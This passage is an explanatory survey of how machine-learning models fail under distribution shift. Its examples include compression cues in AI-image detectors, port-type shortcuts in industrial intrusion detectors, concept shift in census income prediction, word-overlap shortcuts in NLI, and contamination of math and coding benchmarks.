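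When Grommelt and colleagues compressed the generated images, detectors trained on GenImage mostly classified them as real. The detectors may have been relying on the image format, or compression may have destroyed the generators' traces. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers also tested real portraits that had never been compressed. One detector classified 80.4% of these as real, 94.8% after light compression and 100% after heavy compression. Real portraits have no generator traces to destroy, so the detector must have used compression as a sign that a photograph was real.

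Duan produced the same fault on purpose by compressing only the photographs in the training set. The resulting classifier accepted 83% of compressed photographs as real, but only 27% of uncompressed ones. A classifier trained without this mismatch accepted 97.5% of compressed photographs and 92.1% of uncompressed ones. However, the share of generated images it caught fell from 99% to 3% when those images were compressed. Preprocessing can therefore create a false cue in the training data, and it can also erase the real cue from the test images.

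Image size is another cue in GenImage. Each generator produces squares of a fixed size, from 128 to 1,024 pixels wide, while the photographs vary in size. Resizing the images to fit the network leaves traces of their original size, as it did in Saleknia and Sabokrou's experiments. A detector trained on BigGAN's 128-pixel images classified most photographs as real but made more mistakes on very small ones.

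To remove the size and compression cues, Grommelt and colleagues kept only photographs of about 512 pixels with one compression setting, and compressed generated images of that size in the same way. This left 75,000 of the 320,000 training images. Average accuracy over the eight generators still rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for a ResNet-50, and from 74.1% to 85.8% for a transformer. But removing the cues lowered accuracy by about 7 points for detectors trained on Stable Diffusion and tested on Wukong, whose images are the same size. The size cue had apparently inflated the earlier accuracy.

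Assuming perfect accuracy was possible, the cleaning recovered about 11 of the 28 points that the ResNet-50 had lost. Other accidental differences between the real and generated images could account for some of the rest. For example, Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION's web images, while the photographs in GenImage come from ImageNet, so a detector might learn to tell those two sources apart.

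The same fault may have inflated DIRE's original results. The dataset its makers built also combines JPEG photographs with PNG fakes, so a detector that recognized only the file format would do well on every generator in it, including those held out of training. This is a conjecture, because Grommelt and colleagues did not test DIRE. Researchers now often correct for the problem. For example, *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) follows an established protocol of compressing all of GenImage's generated images before testing.

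### Generators released after training

B-Free, a detector from 2025, shows what remains after such corrections. Its makers matched the content and processing of real and generated training images to avoid accidental cues. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) compares it with other detectors on many generators. These are some of the scores out of 100:

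| Generator | DeFake | B-Free | FOX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 80.5 | 98.9 | 99.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 85.7 | 78.2 | 84.1 |
| Midjourney v6.1 | 77.0 | 88.5 | 91.0 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 72.5 | 60.2 | 72.9 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 75.3 | 72.1 | 76.3 |

B-Free scores 39 points lower on GPT-Image-1.5 than on Stable Diffusion 1.4, although its training data had few of GenImage's faults. FOX, a newer detector, scores 27 points lower. All three detectors do better on GPT-Image-2 than on the older GPT-Image-1.5, so newer generators aren't always harder to detect, and the traces a generator leaves in its images probably matter more than its age.

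Images from a new generator can lie outside the range of the old data, like the new inputs in the number example, and cleaning the old data can't add images like them. Developers need either a trace that all generators share, which may not exist, or examples from the new generator. *Automated In-the-Wild Data Collection for Continual AI Generated Image Detection* (2026) takes the second approach and updates detectors with at most 305 images from each of 19 recent generators.

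### Images, video and sound in circulation

For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes in 2024. They tested three open-source detectors for each medium, first as published and then after further training on 60% of the collection. The table gives the mean AUCs of the open-source detectors and the AUC of the best commercial system.

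| Medium | Original test data | Circulating media | After further training | Best commercial system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

The published detectors were barely better than chance. The fall for video is 50% in the paper's abstract but 41% in its detailed results. Some of the loss came from harder material, because users often submitted items they couldn't judge themselves. The commercial systems' audio scores are probably too high, since the labellers consulted commercial detectors in doubtful cases.

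Further training helped with some new kinds of fake but not with others. Two of the video detectors had been 21.3% less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models than on other videos. After training on a set that included such videos, the difference shrank to 5.4%, which suggests that missing examples had caused most of it. But for videos in which something other than a face was altered, the difference grew from 17.4% to 35.5% after further training.

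*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online, often as evidence for a claim about an event, and 638 real photographs of similar subjects. All ten specialised image detectors had lower balanced accuracy on it than they averaged on eight older benchmarks. The detector that did best on the older benchmarks fell from 95.0% to 60.6%. It wrongly flagged 1.7% of the real photographs but caught only 22.8% of the fakes. The detectors' AUCs also fell, by 7 to 45 points, so a new cut-off would not repair the loss.

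General-purpose models had an average balanced accuracy of 73.1%, compared with 58.0% for the specialised detectors. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest, at 79.2%. These models can use knowledge about the world. Kimi K3, for example, rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived that wildfire. The models also rely on what surrounds the picture. When Yu and colleagues cropped 12 posts to remove both a sign of AI generation and the text of the claim, the share of fakes these models caught fell by 45 points. Some of the models may also have seen the circulating images in training.

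Every kind of model had trouble with small edits. The benchmark pairs 20 edited photographs with their originals, and for 17 of the pairs most models classified both versions as real. In one pair, someone had removed two parked vehicles to show that a fire hazard was gone, and none of the 24 models distinguished the two versions. Almost all of an edited picture like this is still the original photograph, so a detector that checks the whole image for a generator's traces has little to find.

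### Attacks on industrial networks

In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) studied small models that flag attacks on networks of industrial sensors and machines. They trained a decision tree and three neural networks on the Edge-IIoTset dataset and tested them on two others, Gotham and WUSTL-IIoT. All the models used the same 16 inputs, which describe a record's protocol, its control flags and the type of port (a number that usually identifies a service) at each end.

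The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are real attacks) and recall (another name for sensitivity). The last row is calculated from the share of attacks in each dataset (about 50%, 10.6% and 7.3%).

| Model | Edge-IIoTset | Gotham | WUSTL-IIoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.972 | 0.180 | 0.134 |
| Feed-forward network | 0.972 | 0.253 | 0.104 |
| Convolutional network | 0.971 | 0.192 | 0.102 |
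| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 0.971 | 0.275 | 0.093 |
| Flagging everything as an attack | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

On WUSTL-IIoT, every model did worse than a rule that flags all traffic as an attack. Little of the fall in F1 comes from attacks being rarer, which lowers F1 even when a model's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same. With its original rates, the decision tree would have scored an F1 of about 0.95 on Gotham and 0.93 on WUSTL-IIoT.

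Hakim and colleagues also report that WUSTL-IIoT looks easier than Gotham on "balanced" samples and harder on natural ones, probably because the balanced samples contained unequal shares of attacks. Their precision, recall and accuracy figures imply that attacks made up about 37% of the balanced WUSTL-IIoT sample and 10% of the Gotham one.

The five inputs that contributed most to the answers of the decision tree and the feed-forward network were all port types. They made up an estimated 83% of the total contribution of all inputs in the tree and 73% in the network. The tree relied most on whether a record had no destination port, which was true of 40.5% of attack records in the training data but only 0.42% in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL-IIoT.

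Hakim and colleagues had grouped the port numbers into four broad types to stop models from memorising them, but the models still used ports as a shortcut. They argue that this reliance is enough to explain the collapse, though they did not retrain the models without ports. They also cite a study by Bilal and colleagues that excluded ports and still found losses of up to 30 points between datasets.

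The two causes are harder to separate here than in images. The missing ports could come from the attacks in the training data or from how its makers recorded traffic. WUSTL-IIoT also has no control flags, so Hakim and colleagues filled those inputs with zeros. The missing flags result from how the traffic was recorded rather than from a new kind of attack. Nobody has run a test on these records equivalent to recompressing a photograph.

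Labelled data from the new network helped some of the models. With 2,961 records from Gotham, the recurrent network's F1 rose to 0.585, but with 14,805 it was only 0.429. The decision tree improved only with 14,805 records, from 0.170 to 0.638. The feed-forward network gained almost nothing (0.264 to 0.289), and the convolutional network did not improve at all. The tree had an advantage because Hakim and colleagues retrained it on the old and new data together but tuned the neural networks only on the new data. Even the best result was far below the 0.97 that all four models had reached on data from the original network.

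## Predicting income in other US states: when the right answer changes

A model can fail in a new place because the right answer for the same input is different there, even if the model takes no shortcut and meets no unfamiliar kind of input. For example, people of a given age, education and occupation may typically earn more than $50,000 in California and less than that in Alabama. A model that has learned California's incomes perfectly is then wrong about Alabama's. In *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026), a model trained on Californian census records, using 17 personal characteristics but no geography, over-predicted mean income by 28.6% in Alabama, 23.2% in Oregon, 14.0% in Texas and 8.0% in Massachusetts.

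Much of the research uses ACS Income, a task built from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. A model gets nine characteristics of a person, including age, education, occupation and weekly working hours, and predicts whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. The data cover 1.6 million working people in the 50 states and Puerto Rico, and each of these 51 places is a domain.

### Splitting a gap in two

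When a model does worse in a new state, the population may include more people whose incomes are hard to predict (covariate shift), or the same kinds of people may earn different amounts (concept shift). *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a way to measure how much each contributes.

Suppose a model errs on 10% of group A and 30% of group B, and B makes up 20% of the training population. In the new state B makes up 50%, and the model's error on B is 40%. The total error rises by 11 points:

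- Old state: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%
- New state: 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25%

If we change the mix first, the error rises 6 points, from 14% to 20%, and changing the relation then adds another 5. If we change the relation first, it adds only 2 points, because B is still a fifth of the population. Changing the mix then adds 9. Concept shift therefore accounts for 45% or 18% of the loss, depending on the order.

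Cai and colleagues avoid choosing an order by measuring the changed relation on a shared population that lies between the two. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of people with characteristics x in the old and new states, their weight in the shared population is

s(x) ∝ p(x)·q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

This is high only for people who are common in both states. In the example, the shared population is 68% A and 32% B, and the calculation has three steps:

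1. Move from the old mix to the shared mix, keeping the old error rates. The error rises from 14% to 16.3%.
2. Keep the shared mix and switch to the new error rates. The error rises to 19.5%.
3. Move from the shared mix to the new mix. The error rises to 25%.

The relation therefore accounts for 3.2 points and the mix for 7.8. These figures depend on how the shared population is defined, which is a matter of convention. Cai and colleagues list other reasonable definitions and report that their qualitative conclusions changed little with the choice. If we weight people by the smaller of the two frequencies, for instance, the relation here accounts for 2.9 points instead of 3.2.

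Real records contain too many combinations of characteristics to count. Cai and colleagues instead train a classifier to tell old records from new ones, and give the most weight to the records it classifies with the least confidence. This requires labels from both states and enough people who could have come from either. If the classifier can always tell the two apart, as Zech and colleagues' network nearly could with the sources of X-rays, there is no shared population in which to compare the two relations.

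### How often the relation is to blame

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied the method to census and traffic data. They tested 22 training methods with 200 settings each, including logistic regression, neural networks, group-robust training and XGBoost. XGBoost combines many small decision trees and usually does well on tabular data, and they used the best XGBoost model to split each drop in accuracy. In the table, R² measures how closely all the models' accuracies follow a straight line.

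| Task | Shift | Drop (points) | Share due to concept shift (%) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89 | 0.19 |
| Income above $50,000 | California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65 | 0.50 |
| Same address as a year ago | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82 | 0.37 |
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100 | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62 | 0.38 |
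| Severe traffic accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60 | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13 | 0.75 |
| Income above $50,000 | California, mostly young to mostly older | 11.2 | 0 | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues created the last shift artificially to get a strong covariate shift, because the natural shifts between places were mostly concept shift. In the two cases where the change in the mix of people dominated, models with higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy also tended to have higher out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. In the other six, the linear trend that Miller and colleagues had found was weak or almost absent, and the ranking of methods changed from one shift to another. The share of concept shift doesn't predict R² precisely, though. The taxi data have the highest share but a higher R² than the accident data, which have one of the lower shares.

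These settings include 169 possible pairs of source and target. In 87.2% of the pairs with a drop of more than 8 points, concept shift caused more than half of the drop. This figure excludes pairs with smaller drops, and 150 of the 169 pairs have one of three states as their source. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, later examined 7,650 pairs with every state as a source and also found mainly concept shift. But their charts dividing the drop by type of shift show only the 500 pairs per task where concept shift was strongest.

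The Californian model's accuracy falls from 81.7% in California to 71.4% in Puerto Rico, but this drop of 10.3 points understates how badly it does there. In the full dataset, 58.9% of Californians and 89.4% of Puerto Ricans earn less than $50,000. If the test sample had the same proportions, a rule that predicts everyone earns less than $50,000 would be right 89.4% of the time in Puerto Rico, and the Californian model would make almost three times as many mistakes as that rule.

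### A variable that nobody recorded

Liu and colleagues conjecture that concept shift is common in tables because they leave out things that affect the answer. Write U for an unrecorded variable. The relation that a model can learn is an average over U:

P(Y|X) = Σᵤ P(Y|X, U = u) · P(U = u|X)

Suppose that among managers with a degree, 80% of those who speak fluent English earn more than $50,000, compared with 30% of the others. If 90% of these managers are fluent in one place, 75% of them earn that much, and the best prediction is "yes". If only 20% are fluent in another place, 40% earn that much, and the best prediction is "no". English affects income in the same way in both places, but for a model given only the job and the degree, the relation between its inputs and income has changed. If the inputs also include English ability, this concept shift becomes a covariate shift.

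Liu and colleagues tried this on the real data. They trained one model on Californian labels and one on Puerto Rican labels, both weighted to the shared population, and looked for people for whom the two models' predictions differed. The differences were large for college-educated people in fields such as management, finance and education. They suspected that language mattered in these jobs, so they added each person's English ability from the original survey. The OOD gap shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, and accuracy in Puerto Rico was 79.7%.

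That is still well below the 89.4% for answering "no" every time, so the new variable can't have fixed everything. It may also have helped by luck. Weak English could simply indicate that someone lives in Puerto Rico, where incomes are lower for many reasons, and a model that had learned to predict low incomes for Californians with weak English would be right for the wrong reason. Adding the variable made no significant difference in South Dakota.

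Cai and colleagues ran a cleaner test, in which they knew which variable was missing. They left out education when training a model to predict whether people in West Virginia had a job. The model's accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. Their method attributed much of the drop in accuracy to concept shift, and adding education to the inputs raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

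### What can repair the gap

Reweighting the existing data works for some covariate shifts. When Cai and colleagues trained an employment model on a sample with too many people aged 25 or under, reweighting raised its accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. When the sample contained nobody over 25, they needed new data from other age groups, which raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

More data from California, however varied, won't teach a model to predict incomes in a state where people with the same characteristics earn different amounts. It will only make the model's predictions for California more precise. Data from other states can help because they include different relations between characteristics and income. In *Predicting data value before collection* (2025), models trained on one state predicted incomes across the whole US poorly, and models trained on an equal mix of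 five states did better. Training on a mix moves the model towards the average relation, which may still be wrong for a particular state.

Invariant features don't solve the problem either. In the invented example, the same job and degree should give "yes" in one place and "no" in the other, so no function of those two features can be right in both. A method that keeps only features with a stable relation to income would have to discard information that is useful in both places. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on eight tabular datasets. XGBoost, trained with ordinary empirical risk minimisation, averaged 77.0% accuracy on out-of-distribution data, against 73.3% for a neural network trained the same way and 64.9% for invariant risk minimisation. These are averages over random settings, and careful tuning might have helped the invariant method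 more than the others.

They also restricted the inputs to those that plausibly cause the outcome, which in theory should be the most stable. XGBoost's OOD accuracy was then only 69.9%. Reddy and colleagues' explanation is that an input that doesn't cause the outcome can still carry information about an unrecorded variable that does.

Adding labelled data from the new place addresses the problem directly, and even a small amount can help. Liu and colleagues added 250 labelled examples from Puerto Rico to 20,000 from California. Accuracy improved more when the 250 came from the group where the two places differed most than when they were chosen at random.

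Zeng and colleagues used even fewer labels. They wrote each record out as sentences, converted these into numbers with a language model, and trained a small neural network on the result. Further training on 32 people from the target state raised the F1 score for predicting public health insurance, averaged over the two classes, by 1.2 points across all pairs of states. For the 500 pairs with the strongest concept shift, the gain was 5.4 points. They used another 32 labels to choose the method's settings. On the income task, using all 64 labels to choose settings worked nearly as well.

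### Models pretrained on many tables

Tabular foundation models are pretrained on huge numbers of tables, many of them artificial. To make a prediction, they take the labelled training records as part of their input and need no further training. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine of them on voting, loan repayment and lead in children's blood. They report that AUC was 0.003 to 0.060 lower on the OOD data. Pretraining on real tables rather than artificial ones raised scores slightly but did not narrow the gap between in-distribution and OOD scores.

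Loza and colleagues also found that models with higher ID scores tended to have higher OOD scores, as earlier work on the same benchmark had found for older models. On loan repayment, however, the models with the best OOD scores had only moderate ID scores. The overall trend doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues, because Loza and colleagues compared only a few models on three datasets and didn't separate the two kinds of shift. The AUC can also miss some effects of concept shift, since it may stay high when everyone in a new state earns less but their order by income hardly changes.

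On the income task, moving a model between some states lowers its score only slightly. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026), the foundation model TabPFN scored an average of 79.6 when trained and tested in the same state (Arizona, Massachusetts or Michigan) and 78.2 when trained in one of them and tested in another. A newer version, TabPFN-3.5, lost about as much. Moving from California to Puerto Rico is evidently an extreme case.

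### Whether concept shift is always a missing variable

Formally, we can always attribute a change in the right answer to a missing variable, because we can count the state itself as a variable, and the relation is fixed once we know the state. But recording the state would teach a model trained only on Californians nothing, since its value would never vary. Reddy and colleagues give the example of food stamps, for which every state sets its own eligibility rules. A column describing these rules would help only if the training data came from states with different rules and the new state's rules were similar to some of them.

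Even with many training states, a new state can fall outside their range. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) tested income models that also used a summary of each state's population. On unseen states, the model with a fixed summary had a mean squared error of 1.18, compared with 0.61 for a version that learned what to summarise. The main reason was Alaska, whose summary was far from that of any training state.

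Liu and colleagues expect less concept shift in image tasks because people usually label a photograph by looking at it, so the picture contains most of what determines the label. This argument is convincing for photographs of cows but weaker for medical images, where the label may depend on a doctor's report or on tests that the image doesn't show. Mount Sinai's looser rule for pneumonia and the puzzling glaucoma labels in G1020 are closer to the census case, since a better network can't recover information that the pixels don't contain.

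A network can also create concept shift by discarding part of the picture. Cai and colleagues applied their method to satellite images, using the networks' features instead of the raw pixels. For a network trained with ERM, most of the drop in performance came from a changed mix of features. DANN, which matches features across domains, reduced that part of the drop, but the part caused by a changed relation between features and labels grew, and overall accuracy in the new domain was no better. Here the missing information may still be in the image, and a network with better features could use it without new labels. In the census data, no network can recover how well a person speaks English from the table's nine columns.

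## Language models on newly written tests

Researchers can test an income model on data from another state because they know which state its training data came from. Outsiders rarely know what a large language model's developers trained it on, so they can't easily tell which tests are out-of-distribution (OOD). Instead, they often write new tests and compare a model's scores on the new and old ones. This approach worked well for the smaller language models of the late 2010s, whose task-specific training sets were public.

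### Word overlap in sentence pairs

In natural language inference, a model gets two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. MNLI, a standard training set for this task, has 392,702 pairs. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models handled some of them with a crude rule, answering "implies" whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first. This rule gives the right answer for "The tall pilot thanked the nurse" and "The pilot thanked the nurse", but the wrong one for "The pilot thanked the nurse" and "The nurse thanked the pilot".

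MNLI provides little training signal against the rule or its two narrower versions. Each row of the table includes the pairs in the rows below it.

| The second sentence | "Implies" is right | "Implies" is wrong | Accuracy of the rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only words from the first | 2,158 | 261 | 89 |
| Is an unbroken stretch of the first | 1,274 | 72 | 95 |
| Is a complete grammatical unit of the first | 1,004 | 58 | 95 |

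A model may not learn much even from the 261 exceptions. In 133 of them, the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model can classify these correctly with another shortcut based on negation. The other 128 are about 6% of the remaining pairs, close to the share of mismatched birds in Waterbirds. Getting all 261 wrong would lower accuracy on the training set by less than 0.1 percentage points.

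McCoy and colleagues then built a test called HANS from 30,000 new pairs. The word-overlap rule applies to all of them and gives the right answer for half. They trained four models on MNLI, including BERT, a pretrained network among the best at the time, which scored 84.1% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, all four were almost always right when the correct answer was "implies". On the other half, where guessing would score 50%, the models scored below 10% in most cases. BERT got 0% on pairs that swap the subject and the object.

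HANS is harder than MNLI for people too. Online workers scored 76% on it, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study. But they did about equally well on both halves of HANS (75% and 77%), so they weren't following the rule.

BERT had probably learned the grammar it needed, since earlier tests had shown that it could tell subjects from objects. It hardly used it, like the Waterbirds network that could recognise birds but classified them by the background. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS, and its MNLI score rose slightly to 84.4%.

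The fix was incomplete. Another version of the added data included passive sentences where "implies" was the wrong answer but none where it was right. BERT then misclassified every passive sentence where "implies" was the right answer, so it had apparently replaced one shortcut with another.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated the search for such cues. A language model proposes patterns as short pieces of code, and statistical tests keep those that predict a label. Another model then edits the pattern out of a sentence pair without changing the right answer, to test whether the classifier depended on it. BERT depended on nine of the ten patterns tested, and RoBERTa, a similar network, on six. Retraining on groups balanced for these cues raised HANS accuracy by up to 12.58 points.

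### Judging answers without the picture

Ravuru and Srivastava also found spurious cues in data for reward models. A reward model gives an answer a score, which developers use to train a language model or to choose among its answers. It learns from pairs in which a person or another model has marked one answer as better. If r₁ is the score of the better answer and r₂ that of the worse one, the loss is

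−ln( 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))) )

The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the marked preference. A lead of 2 points, for example, gives a probability of 88% and a loss of 0.13.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, ran a cross-dataset evaluation of reward models for questions about pictures, using three datasets. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V chose the better answers. In POVID, the worse answers are good answers with false details inserted. In RLHF-V, people corrected a model's mistakes. The table shows the percentage of the time each reward model preferred the better answer. Guessing would score 50%.

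| Training data | Test on VLFeedback | Test on POVID | Test on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

The average was 91.4% in-distribution (ID) and 68.1% out-of-distribution (OOD). Dataset size doesn't explain the differences between rows. When Li and colleagues cut VLFeedback from 79,000 instructions to 3,000, the average OOD score of the model trained on it fell only from 79.3% to 78.8%. The model trained on POVID's 16,000 instructions averaged 53.9%.

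Reward models trained and tested without pictures scored 85.4%, 99.5% and 85.5% on their own datasets, on average only 1.2 points lower than with pictures. In POVID, inserting false details tends to add descriptions unrelated to the question, so a model can identify the worse answer from the text alone.

Answer length was another cue, but its direction varied between datasets. The better answer was longer in 31.5% of POVID's training pairs and 67.8% of RLHF-V's. If ties are rare, always choosing the shorter answer would therefore be right about 68% of the time on POVID and 32% on RLHF-V. The text-only models did nearly as well on test pairs balanced for length, so length was only part of the shortcut.

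To correct for text-only cues, Li and colleagues trained a text-only model alongside the full one and gave each training pair the weight

L_text / (L_text + L_full)

where the two terms are the models' losses on that pair. Suppose the full model gives the right preference a probability of 70%. If the text-only model gives it 95%, the weight is 0.13, and if the text-only model gives it 30%, the weight is 0.77. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the text can't settle.

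Correcting the reward model raised the average out-of-distribution score from 68.1% to 78.5% and lowered the in-distribution score from 91.4% to 90.2%. Another model's score on a general picture-question test fell from 43.4 to 39.9 when the ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V picked the best of 64 answers from it. When the corrected reward model picked the answers, the score rose from 43.4 to 44.5.

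About half of the original 23-point gap remained. Some of it may be concept shift, because the standards for which answer is better may differ between GPT-4V, the human correctors and the procedure for inserting errors. The method worked because Li and colleagues had guessed where the shortcut was. They suggest replacing the text-only model to target other cues, but someone would still have to identify those cues first.

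### When nobody knows the training distribution

"In-distribution" has a clear meaning for these reward models and for BERT on MNLI, because researchers can hold out a random part of the task data. A general-purpose language model has no such held-out set for school mathematics or programming. Its developers train it on a large share of the public web, then on further examples and exercises. That data may include a public test, discussions of it, or thousands of similar questions. The same kind of domain contamination made CLIP look better at generalising to drawings than it was.

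Writing new questions ensures that the model hasn't seen those exact ones, but it doesn't make them out-of-distribution. If a model does worse on them than on an old test, the old questions may have leaked into its training data. Its developers may also have tuned it to the old test's style, for example by training on similar questions or keeping the version that scored best on that test. The new questions may also require something the model hasn't learned, or they could be harder, as the pictures in ImageNetV2 were.

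The effect of leaked questions depends on how good the model already is. Suppose a share f of the old questions has leaked, the model gets all of those right, and its accuracy on unseen questions of the same difficulty is a. Its old score is then f + (1 − f)a, which is higher than its new score by

f(1 − a)

For a model with 70% accuracy on unseen questions, an 8-point drop would mean that 27% of the old questions had leaked. For a model with 95% accuracy, the drop can't exceed 5 points even if every question has leaked.

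### A school-mathematics test written twice

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, applied ImageNetV2's approach to GSM8k, a popular set of word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Their new test, GSM1k, contains 1,205 problems that people wrote without help from a language model.

Zhang and colleagues tried to make their new test match GSM8k closely. Writers saw three GSM8k problems and had to write a new one that took the same number of steps to solve. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and Zhang and colleagues discarded the problem if the answers differed. Finally, they removed problems until the sizes of the answers were distributed as in GSM8k, because language models have more trouble with large numbers.

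GSM1k seems to match GSM8k well. People shown four GSM8k problems and one from GSM1k picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. Unlike with ImageNetV2, harder questions are therefore unlikely to explain a drop in models' scores on GSM1k.

The models with the largest drops scored about 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. Nearly every version of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral AI's models did worse on the new test. With 1,205 problems, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 3.9 points, so a small drop in one model could be chance, but the same drop across a whole family is harder to explain that way. Even the models with large drops hadn't only memorised answers. Phi-2, for example, lost 6% but still solved more than half of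 the new problems.

The leading models of 2024, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, did about as well on the new test as on the old one. Zhang and colleagues considered two explanations. These developers may have been more careful to keep test questions out of the training data, or their models may reason well enough that having seen the questions makes little difference. They lean towards the second because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The formula supports this explanation, since leaked questions can hardly raise the score of a model that would have solved them anyway. For the same reason, the small drops don't show that no questions leaked.

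To look for leaks directly, Zhang and colleagues measured how probable each model found the text of GSM8k's test problems. For a text of c characters, split into tokens (words or parts of words) x₁, x₂ and so on, the measure is

(1/c) Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ | all earlier tokens)

A model that has memorised a text predicts each next token with high probability, so the text's log-likelihood is closer to zero. Models that assigned higher probability to the old problems tended to lose more accuracy on the new ones. The rank correlation was 0.36, although the paper's abstract gives 0.36 as the squared correlation.

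Several exceptions suggest that leaked questions are only part of the explanation. The Llemma models assigned high probability to GSM8k's problems, and their makers had found a few of these problems in the training data, but the models scored almost as well on GSM1k. Math-Shepherd, a version of a Mistral model trained further on mathematical solutions, had one of the largest drops in score, although it assigned relatively low probability to GSM8k's problems. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this further training gave the model information about how to solve GSM8k's problems without including the problems themselves.

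The measure is also crude, since the models with the highest and lowest values were two versions of Mixtral-8x22b, with similar drops in accuracy. Later training can evidently change the probability a model assigns to a text without changing how much the model benefits from having trained on it.

GSM1k can't fully measure tuning to the old test's style, because it shares that style. A model trained on thousands of lookalike word problems would do well on both tests and might still fail on problems worded differently. The drops therefore reflect only leaked questions and tuning too narrow to carry over to problems that people can't tell apart from the originals.

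### New numbers and new wording

Changing the old questions takes less work than writing new ones. In one GSM8k problem, James writes a 3-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the solver must work out how many pages he writes in a year. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. If the letters are 5 pages long, the answer is 1,040, so a model that has only memorised "624" will get the new version wrong.

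Zhang and colleagues describe earlier work by Srivastava and colleagues (2024), who turned test problems into small programs that generate new versions with different numbers. The results suggested that many models, including the leading ones at the time, had inflated scores on MATH, a harder mathematics test. Xu and colleagues (2024) instead reworded the problems and checked whether models did better on the original wording.

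A drop in accuracy after the numbers are changed is good evidence that a model depended on the exact question, as long as the new numbers don't make the arithmetic harder. The absence of a drop is weaker evidence that the model can solve new problems, because a model that has memorised the steps of James's problem can put in any number of pages and still be unable to solve a problem with different steps. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue for writing new problems, since changing the numbers covers only a tiny part of what a test could ask.

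Once a newly written test is public, it can end up in the training data of later models, as GSM8k did. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private at first but promised to publish it by June 2025.

### Why SWE-bench Verified lost its value

SWE-bench Verified tests programming with 500 problems from 12 public Python projects. Each problem consists of a bug report, the code before the repair, and hidden checks. A model must change the code so that it passes all the checks. OpenAI selected the problems in 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 candidates, and leading AI developers then used the test widely.

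OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests required details that were not in the bug report, such as a particular function name, and others checked for fixes to different bugs.

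That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole test. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, barely above the best score at the time. The true share could be larger, because OpenAI audited only problems that were hard for o3. The research group Epoch AI also labels the test flawed on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, but cites an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the problems have errors.

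OpenAI's other reason was that models had been trained on some of the problems. OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three models from different companies, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the bug report for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did this from a problem's ID alone.

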